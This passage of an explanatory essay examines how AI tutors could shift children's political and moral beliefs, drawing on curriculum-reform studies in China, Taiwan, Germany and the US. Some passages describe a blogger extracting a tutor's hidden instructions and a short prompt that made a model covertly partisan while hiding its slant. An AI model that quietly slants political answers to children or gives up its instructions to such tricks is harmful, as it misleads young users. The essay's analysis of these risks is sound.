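# How Much AI Tutors Could Shape Children's Political and Moral Beliefs

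## What is an AI tutor, and how could it influence what a child believes?

An AI tutor is a program that teaches one student at a time through ordinary conversation, asking questions and giving feedback. It runs on a large language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT, which is trained on an enormous amount of text to produce plausible continuations and then trained further to answer as an assistant. Tutoring software is much older than these models. AutoTutor, a well-known early system, also taught by conversation, but people had to write its subject knowledge and feedback rules by hand. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a single written prompt is now enough to produce a fluent tutor, and that systems such as Khanmigo, from the American nonprofit Khan Academy, already reach millions of students. Some governments have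 begun to put such tutors into whole school systems.

Most research on AI tutors tests whether children learn more mathematics or write better essays. No long-run trial appears to have measured whether spending years with a tutor changes a child's political and moral beliefs. Any estimate therefore has to rely on related evidence: what happened when governments rewrote school curricula, how teachers and mentors affect students' values, and how far conversations with chatbots change adults' views. How well that evidence applies to AI tutors depends on how they work.

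### What goes into an answer

The research paper *DeepTutor* (2026) includes, as a baseline for comparison, about the simplest tutor anyone could build. Each reply comes from one call to a language model with three inputs:

answer = LLM(p, H, ctx)

Here p is the system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer, which in this case tells the model to act as a helpful and patient tutor. H is the conversation so far, and ctx is the student's newest message with a passage from stored course material pasted in front of it. The software reassembles these inputs each time the child sends a message, and the child sees only that message and the reply.

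Commercial tutors have more parts, but the influences on an answer still sort into five layers, and different people control each of them.

| Layer | What it contributes | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | General knowledge, habits of phrasing and emphasis | The AI lab that trains it; the tutoring company, by switching models |
| Company's instructions | Role, teaching method, limits on topics and answers | The tutoring company, within rules the lab sets |
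| Curriculum material | The exercise, textbook passage or source in front of the model | Publishers, the company, the school; sometimes the student, by uploading a file |
| Memory of the student | Past work, skill estimates, earlier conversations | The company decides what to keep and use; the student supplies the content |
| Teacher's settings | Language, voice, access | Teachers and district administrators, from the options the company offers |

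Tutoring companies mostly rent the underlying model. *AI Tutors* (Bailey and Warner, 2024), a debate in the journal *Education Next*, describes Khanmigo as a platform around OpenAI's GPT-4, and AI for Education's *Real Talk About GenAI Applications in Education* reports that Khan Academy picked among several OpenAI models according to the task. Model swaps are routine. In a 2026 account of six months of product tests, Khan Academy describes moving the part of Khanmigo that checks mathematics to a faster model and keeping the change because waiting time fell and accuracy held. The tests tracked how long students waited, whether they solved the next problem unaided and how actively they engaged. They also checked for problems such as math errors and giving the answer away. These measures are sensible for a math tutor, but they would not detect a change in how the tutor describes a political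 subject such as a strike.

Labs can also train teaching habits into the model itself. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) cites LearnLM, whose developers added examples of good teaching to the later stages of training so that the model would follow instructions about how to teach. Such training can have side effects, and Adak and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model on student–tutor dialogue made it less factual and less truthful.

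The company's instructions are written in ordinary prose. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, explains that the company's prompt tells Khanmigo to ask leading questions and perhaps offer a step, but not to give the answer. With early models, Khan Academy's engineers resorted to capital letters and to telling the model that the "fate of the world depends on you not giving the answer", according to AI for Education. Study mode, ChatGPT's tutoring feature, also ran on written instructions when it launched, though OpenAI said in *Introducing study mode* (2025) that it planned to train the same behaviour into its main models later. Anyone who wants to inspect a tutor may be able to extract its written instructions, but can't do the same with behaviour that exists only in a model's weights. On the day study mode launched, Willison (2025), a programmer, blogged about it and used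 a few simple tricks to get ChatGPT to reveal what was probably the full set of study-mode instructions.

For products that use OpenAI's models, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for model behaviour, ranks the instructions a model should follow. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Next come OpenAI's system-level rules, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. In Khanmigo's case, the developer is Khan Academy and the user is the child. Objectivity on disputed questions is a user-level default, so an explicit instruction from either of them can switch it off. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user then asks about affirmative action, OpenAI considers a flat "No" with a supporting argument to be the correct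 response.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends this design by arguing that an explicit instruction keeps the shift in viewpoint transparent. The shift is transparent to whoever wrote the instruction, but OpenAI concedes in the *Model Spec* that the person reading the answer may not know about it. The company promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but it only encourages outside developers to do the same. A child using study mode therefore has a protection that a child using another company's tutor, built on the same model, may lack.

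Curriculum material reaches the tutor as a pasted passage. It may be the exercise on the screen, a textbook section or something the student brings along. *ChatGPT Edu Study Mode Now Available*, a notice from California State University, Northridge, mentions images and PDFs. An AI tutor most resembles an ordinary textbook in this layer, and a school system's existing choices carry over directly.

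The memory layer attracts the most worry, because a program that knows a child well could in principle fit its persuasion to the child. So far, tutors mostly store information about skill. *IntelliCode* (David and Ghosh, 2025) describes a system that keeps estimates of mastery, a list of misconceptions, a review schedule and signals of engagement. Khan Academy found that a summary of a student's recent right and wrong answers raised success on the next problem by 3.4% across 608,000 tutoring conversations, and that including the previous 24 hours of conversation on the same skill raised engagement by about 5%. Many research tutors have no such layer. Of the 88 studies Adak and colleagues coded, 20 modelled the learner explicitly and only 14 used that model to choose what to do next. Study mode, though, can draw on a student's past chats on any subject, which may well include religion, family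 and politics.

Teachers have the least control over how an AI tutor behaves. Khan Academy's *How do I edit my students' Khanmigo settings?* lists language and voice. Other guides in Khan Academy's *Help Center* cover assigning activities, reading a student's chat history and turning the tutor off, and a feature called Focus mode suspends Khanmigo for up to four hours. Skill Struck's *Admin Tools in Chat for Schools* describes another product, in which district administrators can search for a student by name, read that student's chats and add to a list of blocked words. Apart from word blocking, none of these controls changes how a tutor handles a disputed question.

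### One homework question, four routes

Suppose a fourteen-year-old doing homework on the Seattle General Strike, a five-day citywide work stoppage in February 1919, asks an AI tutor, "Why did the workers strike?"

**Choosing and framing the facts.** One true answer about the strike is that shipyard workers had lived under wartime wage controls while prices climbed, that they did not get the raise they wanted, and that other unions walked out in sympathy. Another true answer is that the unions shut down a major city soon after the Russian Revolution, that some of their supporters hoped for workers' control of industry, and that the mayor treated the strike as an attempted revolution. A child's idea of who was at fault will depend on which answer they read. Leaving out the wage dispute, for example, makes the strikers look like troublemakers. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency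 Training* (2026) lists this omission of explanatory context in its taxonomy of covert political bias and classes it as a bias against the group being described.

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) studied how learning about this same strike and a 1968 student protest from a chatbot affects people's opinions. The 1,912 participants (a figure from the journal's release, *AI biases can influence people's perception of history*, 2026) read summaries from GPT-4o or Wikipedia. Accurate summaries that nobody had set up to persuade could still shift opinions. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell calls the effects "modest" but adds that they could compound in someone who often goes to chatbots for facts, as a child with an AI tutor would.

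**Open argument.** The child then asks about the strike: "Were they right to?" Under OpenAI's defaults, the model should present the strongest case for each side of a contested question and take no stance, except on matters like slavery and genocide, which it should plainly call wrong. Users can change this default. If a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change their mind, it should argue for taxes. A child can therefore ask for a one-sided argument about the strike, which is decent practice for a debate. A developer can also set the model up to give one-sided arguments that the child didn't ask for.

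**Praise and marking.** The child next submits a paragraph for comments. Khan Academy's Writing Coach comments on evidence, structure, style, tone and the conclusion, according to AI Engineer's summary of a talk by one of its engineers. If the child concludes that the strike was reckless, the feedback might ask for more evidence and a calmer tone, while a classmate who concludes that it was justified might get "Strong ending!" Neither comment gives an opinion about strikes, but both children would learn which conclusion is accepted with less work. A teacher who read only one of the chats would probably find nothing to object to, because the slant shows only when the two are compared.

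A tutor's questions can influence what a child believes, as can the marks it gives. A tutor that withholds answers has to choose what to ask next. In a lesson about a strike, "How did a family get by on those wages?" draws the child's attention to the workers' hardship, while "Who went without services that week?" draws it to the strike's effect on other people.

An AI tutor can also influence a child through the example its manner sets. When a child asks about a strike, the tutor can admit that historians disagree or sound certain, and it can describe the strikers and the mayor with equal courtesy or sneer at one of them. OpenAI's rulebook gives several examples of a poor manner, including one in which a user asks whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day. The bad answer brings up the unfinished work of justice and suggests supporting a cause, and OpenAI faults it for implying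 that there is a correct way to feel about the holiday. OpenAI also treats a refusal to discuss a polarizing topic as an agenda in itself. A tutor that changes the subject when asked whether the strikers were right may leave the child thinking that polite people avoid talking about strikes. Companies can adjust a tutor's manner deliberately. Adak and colleagues describe work on tutor personas that differ in how directive they are, how they give feedback and how much emotion they show.

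Experiments with chatbots mostly test how facts and arguments affect beliefs. The better evidence on praise and personal example comes from human teachers and mentors, and it is uncertain how far that evidence applies to AI tutors.

### Default slant and directed persuasion

All four routes can carry default slant, which is a political or moral lean in a model's answers that comes from its training and that nobody intended or asked for. Directed persuasion is output that someone has deliberately set up to move the user towards a chosen view. Shu and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between latent biases and prompting biases.

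Making an AI model promote a political view takes little effort. In the experiment in *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), fewer than forty words of instruction made a model partisan. The instructions told it to respond as a "radical right US Republican", gave it a side on the topic, forbade the words "Republican" and "conservative", and asked it to be brief. An equivalent set produced the liberal version. Anyone who can edit a tutor's instructions could do this in a minute, and banning the telltale words makes the bias harder for a reader to spot.

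It does, however, leave a text that an inspector could demand to see. A model's default slant leaves no such text, and the lab itself may not know the slant is there. In its account of its own training, OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that contradicts the rulebook, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. A rule that requires objectivity is therefore weak evidence that a tutor is objective.

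Curriculum material blurs the distinction. Every history textbook reflects deliberate choices, most of them meant to teach the subject well. But a ministry that picks a passage to make children loyal to the government is using directed persuasion, even if the model and the company's instructions are neutral.

### What kind of belief?

"Belief" covers several things, and the strike can involve all of them. One factual belief is that the strike lasted five days. Another, which is harder to check, is that low wages caused it. A view on whether the law should let public employees strike is a policy opinion. Party loyalty is attachment to the party itself, which can survive disagreement with half of its programme. Identity is who the child thinks she is, for instance someone from a union family. A moral judgment might be that it is wrong to cross a picket line, or wrong to walk away from people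 who depend on you.

We can infer little about one of these from evidence about another, and the effects differ sharply between them. A child can learn every fact about the strike and keep the opinion she had before the lesson. Coppock (2019) argues in the book manuscript *Persuasion in Parallel* that people of all sorts shift their political views in the same direction, and by about the same amount, in response to relevant information. If that is right, a slanted tutor would move children from left-wing and right-wing homes alike, though not necessarily enough for either group to change party.

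### How researchers measure a change in belief

Surveys use different scales, so researchers convert shifts into standard deviations (SD), a measure of the typical spread of answers within a group. If attitudes to unions are scored from 0 to 100 and answers typically fall about 20 points from the average, one SD is 20 points and an effect of 0.1 SD is 2 points. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 SD moves a person from the middle of the group to a score higher than about 54% of it, and a shift of 0.5 SD moves them above about 69%. The SD is smaller in a group whose members largely agree, so the same 2-point shift looks larger when measured in SDs.

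For yes-or-no outcomes the standard measure is the persuasion rate, the share of people who did not already hold a view, or act in a certain way, and who come to do so because of a message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, a review of field studies, give it as

f = 100 × (yT − yC) / [(eT − eC) × (1 − y0)]

where yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups that show the behaviour, eT and eC are the shares of each group that received the message, and y0 is the share that would have shown the behaviour with no message at all. Their example is a mailing that urges people to vote. Turnout in the treatment group is 1 percentage point higher than in the control group, which looks feeble. But only 10% of the treatment group got the mailer, and 80% of people would have voted anyway. The rate is 100 × 0.01 / (0.10 × 0.20) = 50%. Half of those whom the mailer reached,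 and who still had room to change, changed. Had everyone in the treatment group received it, the same 1 point would mean a rate of 5%.

Measured persuasion rates vary a good deal. For an experiment in New Haven, DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate 1.0% for mailed reminders to vote and 15.6% for door-to-door canvassing. They also calculate 11.6% for the effect of Fox News on Republican voting and 19.5% for the effect of a free ten-week newspaper subscription on a governor's race. They warn that the rate depends on the quality of the message and on what people believed beforehand. The numerator is a net figure, so anyone who moves away from the message cancels out someone who moves towards it. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, a later paper on the statistics, shows that the usual calculation often overstates the true causal rate. These numbers are best read as rough estimates.

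Much of the strongest evidence on schooling comes from staggered reforms, in which different places adopt the same change in different years. For example, one province might introduce a new civics textbook in 2004 and its neighbour in 2006. Among students who started just before 2004, 40% in the first province and 45% in the second say they trust the courts. Among those who started in 2004 and 2005, when only the first province had the new book, the figures are 50% and 48%. Trust rose by 10 points in the first province and 3 in the second. Subtracting the 3 points, which represent changes common to both provinces, leaves 7 for the textbook. This estimate assumes that trust would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both provinces, and it would be wrong if the first province also hired new teachers that year.

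## What happened to students' beliefs when the curriculum changed?

China carried out a reform much like the imaginary one with the two provinces, but with openly political aims. Its provinces introduced new politics textbooks for senior high schools in different years between 2004 and 2010. The Ministry of Education had announced in 2001 that schooling should give students "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system". Elsewhere, Taiwan rewrote its history courses twice, West German states stopped making religion classes compulsory, and American states changed what biology teachers had to cover about evolution.

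Researchers later surveyed people who had attended school before or after each change. Some beliefs changed a lot, many changed little or not at all, and a few changed in a direction the authorities had not wanted. Researchers in India assigned a classroom programme on gender attitudes by lottery, but no government assigned its new lessons that way, so each estimate depends on how comparable the groups of students were.

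### Trust in the government

The changes to the Chinese textbooks matched the government's stated aims. The word "election" appeared twice in the old politics textbooks and 120 times in the new ones. One new section based the government's authority on the rule of law, and another distinguished orderly political participation, which takes place under the Communist Party's leadership, from disorderly participation. The economics volume compared state-owned companies to the pillars of a skyscraper and blamed unaided markets for waste and widening income gaps.

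For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues emailed the undergraduates of Peking University in spring 2013 and received nearly 2,000 completed surveys. The respondents had entered high school between 2006 and 2009, in 29 provinces. Students who started the year before their province switched to the new curriculum spent three years on the old textbooks and took a university entrance exam on the old material, while those a year behind them studied and were tested on the new material. About 94% of respondents picked the textbook cover that the researchers expected for their province and year of entry, so the rollout seems to have gone as planned.

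Students who had used the new books trusted officials more and thought bribery less common and less effective. They rated China as more democratic but had more doubts about whether ordinary people can judge who should lead them. Both views broadly matched what the textbook committee wanted students to think. They were also more sceptical of free markets. Most of these shifts were between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. Trust in local government rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and in the raw answers, the share of students who rated it 4 out of 5 was nearly 12 percentage points higher under the new curriculum.

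The median persuasion rate across the questions was 8%, and more than a quarter of the questions had rates above 20%. Cantoni and colleagues call these rates large by the standards of media research. That is true of the top quarter, but the median is below the rates that DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate for Fox News and a free newspaper subscription.

Several of the government's aims failed. The new books urged students to "consume green", but students who read them were slightly less inclined to put the environment first, a difference small enough to be chance. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students saw environmental protection as competing with economic growth, which the government also wanted them to value, and that the books didn't give the subject much emphasis. National pride and a sense of unity with ethnic minorities moved in the intended direction, but these changes were also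 small enough to be chance.

Fewer of the students with the new books had bought stocks or bonds, which fits their doubts about markets, but they were not detectably more likely to vote, join political groups or work with minority classmates. Undergraduates in Beijing had few chances to do anything political, since the city had last held a local election in 2011, before the youngest of them arrived. Using a separate survey of Chinese adults, the researchers calculate that the extra trust in local officials might make people 15–20% less likely to join a protest or refuse to pay taxes. That estimate holds only if trust causes the restraint, which a correlation in a survey can't establish.

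The pattern of answers looks more like a real change in opinion than like students repeating what they had been taught. The researchers took most of their questions from ordinary social surveys, and students had never been asked in an exam how much they trusted the police. Answers spread across the whole scale, with 65% of students rating their trust in local government at 3 or below. Trust in banks, foreign investors, non-governmental organisations and people in general did not change, though it might have if the new books had simply made students more agreeable. Science students, for whom the politics exam counted for much less, shifted about as much as humanities students on most topics. However, students who had learned which opinions are safe to express might still answer this way.

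It is hard to know how far the result extends beyond the students who replied. All of them attended Peking University, an elite school, and only 18.6% of its undergraduates took part. In 2014 the researchers took a paper version of the survey to the dormitories and persuaded 347 of 446 students who had ignored the email to fill it in. The estimates for trust, markets and the environment were similar in this group, but the direction of the effect matched on only 8 of all 12 summary measures, and about 6 would match by chance. Peking University students had studied their textbooks unusually hard, which would make the effect larger than in the general population, but they also have a reputation for liberal views, which would make it smaller. The youngest had left high school less than a year earlier and the oldest about four years earlier, so the study provides little evidence about what they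 will believe at forty.

### National identity, and two kinds of backlash

Until 1997, Taiwanese pupils spent three semesters of junior high school studying the history of China. Their textbooks covered Taiwan in one chapter and part of another, and usually used "our country" to mean China. Then a new textbook series, *Knowing Taiwan*, expanded coverage of the island's history from 16 pages to 116 and treated it as separate from China's. Only pupils born in September 1984 or later studied the new series.

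Chen, Lin and Yang (2022), in *Curriculum and National Identity*, used that birthday rule for a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just either side of a cut-off. People born in late August and early September grow up with the same news and elections, so a sudden jump in their answers at the cut-off probably comes from the textbooks. Because too few people are born within a few days of the cut-off, the researchers included everyone born within two years of it, fitted a trend on each side and measured the gap where the trends met.

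At ages 18 to 23, 61% of people who had studied the old books called themselves Taiwanese, rather than Chinese or both. Those who had studied the new books were 18 percentage points more likely to do so. Hardly anyone in this generation called themselves only Chinese, so the new books mainly moved people from "both" to "Taiwanese". The persuasion rate, which divides the effect by the share who would not have called themselves Taiwanese under the old books, is 18.2 / (100 − 60.8), or 46%.

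The whole shift came from students who went on to academic high schools, whose Taiwanese identity rose by about 31 points. Students on the vocational track showed no clear change. Chen and colleagues think the academic students had studied the textbooks harder, for an entrance exam that covered them. This is plausible, but students chose a track after reading the textbooks, so the track is only a rough stand-in for effort. The shift was also concentrated in towns with fewer Hoklo people, the island's largest ethnic group and the one most likely to identify as Taiwanese. The textbooks had less to add where children already heard about Taiwan's separate identity from neighbours and local politicians.

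Although their sense of identity changed, readers of the new books were no more likely to support independence or the parties that favour it. But they were 13 percentage points more likely to agree strongly that Taiwan should declare independence if this would not lead to war, from a starting level of 13%. Chen and colleagues conclude that fear of a Chinese attack was keeping people from supporting independence. However, when they counted everyone who agreed, strongly or not, the difference was about 5 points and could have been due to chance.

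By 2010–2015, when the same age groups were 24 to 33, the gap in identity had closed because readers of the old books had caught up. The share calling themselves Taiwanese had risen from 61% to 79% among them, and from 71% to 83% among readers of the new books. Taiwanese society as a whole was moving that way, and the new books seem to have sped up a change that most of their readers would have made anyway. The study can't show how long a lesson lasts when the rest of society is moving in the opposite direction.

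The 18-point figure is also less certain than it looks. The raw gap between the two groups was only 10 points, and the rest depends on the fitted trends. With a standard error of about 8 points, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 34 points, and leaving out people born in three months of spring 1984 lowers the estimate to 13. Chen and colleagues tried 384 fake reform dates and found a larger jump at only four of them, which is good evidence that something happened in September 1984. But Hong and Lyu, in *Not Always a Panacea*, report that the effect changes sign when they choose the range of birth dates by a standard statistical rule.

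Hong and Lyu studied a later reform. In September 2006, academic senior high schools in Taiwan began teaching the island's history as a separate course, followed by Chinese history, taught as the history of another country. The phrase "our nation" appeared 35 times in the old textbooks, where it usually meant China, and twice in the new ones, where it meant Taiwan. Vocational schools kept the old curriculum, so the researchers could compare changes in identity among academic students with changes among everyone else of the same age.

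Hong and Lyu used a 2013 survey that asked people to rate how Taiwanese they felt from 0 to 10 and, separately, how Chinese. Among students who had taken the new course, Taiwanese identity rose by 0.47 SD. Chinese identity also rose, by 0.39 SD, although the government had hoped to weaken it. Hong and Lyu call this an unintended backlash, but that describes only the rise in Chinese identity. The students also came to feel more Taiwanese, and they didn't think this required them to feel less Chinese.

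Hong and Lyu's explanation is that the new course made identity matter more to students, who then looked for information about both sides. Students who took the course were more likely to say that national identity is an important issue, and more likely to follow both Taiwan-related and China-related media. They were also about 11 points more likely to want the next generation to remember each of four historical events, two from Taiwan's history and two from China's, and they held milder opinions on relations with the mainland. If this account is right, a one-sided course can make students curious about the side it leaves out, at least where they can easily find information about that side.

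The evidence is thin, however, because only 59 of the 327 people in the main sample had taken the new course. A larger pool of 1,550 people, from surveys between 2010 and 2020, supports the main finding that students who had taken the course were more likely to call themselves both Taiwanese and Chinese, and that the difference did not clearly fade over ten years.

On the same simple question, the 1997 books moved people away from answering "both", while the 2006 books moved people towards it. The results may differ partly because the question is crude. In the 2013 survey, nearly half of those who called themselves purely Taiwanese still gave their Chinese identity a score above zero. Timing may also matter, because the students of 2006 had gone through junior high school well after the first reform. They had probably already met the Taiwan-centred account, so meeting it again was less likely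 to surprise them.

A cleaner case of backlash comes from the United States, where states banned German from their schools after the First World War to speed up the assimilation of German immigrants. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of a study by the political scientist Vasiliki Fouka, children of German immigrants who went to elementary school under a ban were more likely to marry other Germans and to give their own children German first names, and less likely to volunteer to fight in the Second World War. They made these choices years later, with no researcher watching, so the findings are hard to explain as careless survey answers.

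The ban removed from schools a language that children heard at home, which is much harsher than rewriting a textbook chapter. It also applied to a minority that had just lived through a war against its country of origin. Fouka's result is therefore a poor guide to the effects of an ordinary biased textbook, but a reasonable warning about lessons that children see as an attack on their families.

In Catalonia, by contrast, schools added Catalan alongside Spanish and changed some of what they taught. Irma Clots-Figueras and Paolo Masella found that students with more exposure to teaching in Catalan felt more Catalan and were more likely to vote for a Catalan regionalist party. The language and content changed at the same time, so we can't tell which caused these effects.

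### Religion and evolution

Families and churches teach children about God long before schools do, so religion is a hard test of a curriculum's influence. West German schools used to give students about 1,000 hours of religious education by the end of high school, compared with 240 hours of physics. The state paid the teachers, but each teacher needed the approval of the Catholic or Protestant church.

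Between 1972 and 2004, eight of the eleven West German states stopped requiring students to attend religious education. *Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?* (Arold, Woessmann and Zierow, 2024) combined three surveys, covering up to 58,000 adults, to compare people who started primary school before and after their state's reform. The reform lowered the share of adults who call themselves religious by 2.9 percentage points, compared with an average of 52.4%. Religiosity measured on the full scale fell by 0.07 standard deviations, and prayer, churchgoing and church membership fell by similar amounts. Membership is the most telling of these measures because German church members pay a church tax on top of their income tax.

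The reform let pupils choose between religion and a new subject, usually called ethics, and most stayed in religion, so the 2.9 points should not be read as the effect of removing 1,000 hours of religious teaching. In North Rhine-Westphalia, which reformed last, the share taking ethics took 17 years to grow from 6% to 21%. Across West German public schools, about 73% of pupils now attend religious education and about 20% attend ethics or a similar subject.

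Dividing 2.9 points by one fifth gives nearly 15 points for each pupil who switched. But this is valid only if the reform had no effect on pupils who stayed in religion classes, and Arold and colleagues think it did. Religion classes changed now that they had a competitor. Bavaria's old Catholic syllabus never mentioned a non-Christian religion, while the 1979 syllabus gave other religions their own section. Children also saw classmates opt out with official approval. The effect of the classes themselves is below 15 points, but its exact size is unknown.

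The reform had no detectable effect on trust, willingness to return favours, volunteering or life satisfaction, nor on political interest, left–right leaning or satisfaction with democracy. This is some reassurance for churches that feared the reform would harm the nation's morals. But pupils who left religion classes took another class about values, so the study compared two kinds of moral education, and we can't infer from it what would happen to a child who had none.

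The reform also had wider effects, including a 1.5-point rise in the share of people in the labour market. The ifo Institute's *Ethics Education Affects Religiosity, Gender Roles, and the Labor Market*, a summary of the 2022 version of the study, also reported that the reform had weakened traditional attitudes to gender roles and marriage. The researchers withdrew that conclusion in the 2024 version because the estimates were too imprecise.

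Even the main result is less certain than a sample of 58,000 suggests, because the people in it come from only eleven states. When the researchers randomly reassigned the reform dates among the states 1,000 times, a little under a tenth of the reassignments produced a fall in religiosity at least as large as the real one. Comparing only people from neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border gave a larger fall, of 0.16 SD. The effect is probably real, but it is small in both estimates.

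The largest estimate comes from the teaching of evolution. American states publish standards for what science teachers should cover, and reviewers scored each state's treatment of evolution in 2000 and 2009. A score of 0 meant no coverage or a creationist version, and 1 meant very thorough coverage. Between those years, scores rose in 22 states and fell in 15. Education Next's *The Costs of Canceling Darwin* reports that Florida's board of education voted 4 to 3 in 2008 for standards that covered evolution in full, replacing standards that had never used the word "evolution". A year later, the Texas board reduced its coverage.

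*Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom* (Arold, 2022) linked the scores to a national survey that asked adults whether human beings developed from earlier species of animals. In the sample of about 1,800 people, 58% said this was true. Going to high school under a score of 1 instead of 0 raised that share by 33 percentage points, for a persuasion rate of 79%. The higher score had no effect on belief in God, churchgoing or political attitudes. In census data covering millions of adults, it also raised the share working in the life sciences by 0.035 percentage points, which is 23% of the usual share. The journal version (Arold, 2024) has the same title and main findings.

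The 33-point estimate is for a change from one end of the scale to the other, and few students experienced a change nearly that large. In Arold's sample of high school students, the average score was already 0.65. If the effect is proportional, a reform that raised a state's score by 0.3 would raise belief in evolution by 10 points. The estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 11 to 55 points. Some of the subgroup estimates are hard to believe, such as the 71-point effect among Black adults.

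Belief also rose much more than knowledge, which is odd. On a national science test at the end of high school, the same full-scale change raised the share of evolution questions that students answered correctly by only 5.8 points, from an average of 32%. The test questions were difficult, though, and the survey asked a single true-or-false question that people could answer by remembering what their biology teacher had said, so for some respondents it may have measured recall as much as conviction.

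The effect varied with upbringing. It was about 45 points for people raised as mainline Protestants, who tend to hold moderate views on evolution, and 18 points for people raised as evangelicals. Arold found smaller effects among people from strongly anti-evolution homes and among people raised without religion, most of whom already accepted evolution.

### Why some effects were large and others nil

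The table gives the main results in standard deviations (SDs). For a yes-or-no answer, the SD is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who say yes. At 61%, the SD is about 0.49, so a shift of 18 points is about 0.37 SD. The sample size for Taiwan's 1997 reform is a rough figure based on Hong and Lyu's estimate that a typical Taiwanese survey reaches about 35 people in each school year.

| Study | What changed | People in the main sample | Main shift |
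|---|---|---|---|
| Arold and colleagues | German pupils could leave religion class | Up to 58,000 | 0.07 SD |
| Cantoni and colleagues | Chinese politics textbooks | Nearly 2,000 | 0.1–0.2 SD |
| Arold | American evolution standards, from 0 to 1 | About 1,800 | 0.67 SD |
| Chen and colleagues | Taiwanese history textbooks, 1997 | Roughly 400 | 0.37 SD |
| Hong and Lyu | Taiwanese history course, 2006 | 327 | 0.47 SD (Taiwanese), 0.39 SD (Chinese) |

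Except in the evolution study, the effects get bigger as the samples get smaller. The reforms differed in many ways, so this could be coincidence, but selective publication would also produce this pattern. A survey of 300 people can detect only a large effect, and researchers seldom publish a study that detects nothing, so the small studies that are published tend to be those that happened to overestimate the effect. If we scale the evolution result to a reform of 0.3, it becomes 0.2 SD and fits the pattern too. When a school subject is thoroughly rewritten, an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 SD is a safer guess than the headline figures from Taiwan or the United States.

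The same students often changed one belief and kept another, and the best explanation is how closely each belief matched the lesson. Sample size can't explain the difference, because the students were the same. Students who learned about evolution came to accept it, but their rate of belief in God didn't change. Young Taiwanese who read that Taiwan has its own history felt more Taiwanese but supported the same parties. Chinese students came to trust officials more, but their trust in banks didn't increase. German adults who had been allowed to skip religion class at school prayed a little less, but their political leaning didn't change. Catalonia's reform is the only case here that clearly changed votes, and it changed the language of teaching as well as the content.

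Teaching a topic directly is not always enough to change students' beliefs about it. China's textbooks covered both the environment and ethnic unity, but neither lesson had a clear effect. On the environment, the government was asking students to value two things that they saw as conflicting.

People's earlier views also matter, but not in a consistent way. In Taiwan, the textbooks had the most effect where Taiwanese identity was weakest, and in the United States, people from moderate homes moved most. But Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, in research that Chen and colleagues cite, found that Nazi indoctrination had its largest effect on people who were already more antisemitic. In China, neither parents' Communist Party membership nor whether a student followed foreign media made a detectable difference. This is close to what we would expect from Coppock's argument that people of all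 sorts move by about the same amount.

Exams probably help a curriculum change students' beliefs. Students have to learn what is in a textbook, usually for a test that affects their future, alongside classmates learning the same thing. This may be why only the academic students in Taiwan changed their views, although China's science students changed theirs with much less at stake. An AI tutor helping a child revise for such an exam would share this advantage when it explains the required material, but not when it offers a stray opinion.

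Knowing who wrote the lesson seems to offer students little protection against its influence. Chinese students know that the Communist Party shapes their textbooks for political reasons, and they could find other accounts online, yet their views moved towards the Party's. Both cases of backlash concerned a more personal matter, the child's own national or ethnic group. The German-American children spoke a language at home that the school was trying to erase. The Taiwanese students had grown up in a society where about 40% of people called themselves both Taiwanese and Chinese, and where other versions of the island's history were easy to find.

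## Do teachers and mentors pass on values?

Children usually study textbooks with a teacher, and teachers have their own opinions. American conservatives have long accused professors of turning students into liberals, and legislatures in Florida and Ohio have restricted what public universities may teach. The strongest test of that accusation found no sign that students pick up their professors' politics. Values have changed more when adults set out to change them, or when one adult spent an afternoon a week with a child for a year.

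### Professors' politics

In *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*, Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026) matched the faculty of 33 state flagships, usually the leading public university in each state, to voter records. At the average flagship, 41% of the faculty were Democrats and 12% were Republicans. For one selective flagship, they also had the transcripts of 43,321 students who started between 2010 and 2018, and voter records showing their party, if any, at the end of college.

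Students at that university did move left. Among those who answered a campus survey more than once, the share calling themselves liberal rose from 61% to 69%. Liberal students also took more courses taught by Democrats, but this could reflect their choice of subject rather than their professors' influence. A student may choose history because she is already liberal, and 63% of history professors at the flagships with departmental data are Democrats.

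To account for this self-selection, Baum and colleagues compared students who took the same course under different instructors. Suppose a Democrat teaches introductory microeconomics in the autumn and someone else teaches it in the spring. Both groups chose the same subject at the same level, and most students probably took it when it fit their schedule. Since 78% of courses had only one section per term, a student who wanted the other instructor would usually have had to wait for another term. If the autumn students then left college more Democratic than the spring students, the instructor would be the most likely reason.

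The comparison covers introductory and intermediate courses, where students have the least choice about when to enroll. It would still be misleading if liberal students put off a course until a liberal taught it, but sections taught by Democrats attracted no more liberals than other sections of the same course.

Before any adjustment, students in a course taught by a Democrat were 0.6 percentage points more likely than others to be Democrats at the end of college. Comparing students within the same course cut the gap to 0.04 points. With all the controls, each course taken with a Democrat was associated with a 0.12-point lower chance of being a Democrat. For 3.2 more lower-level courses with Democrats, which is one standard deviation, the decrease was about 0.4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

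The upper bound is more informative than the estimate. With 95% confidence, taking 3.2 more courses with Democratic instructors raises the share of Democrats by no more than 0.46 percentage points, from an average of 36%, or about 22 extra Democrats in each entering class. That is less than 0.01 SD, compared with 0.1–0.2 SD for most of the shifts that followed China's new textbooks.

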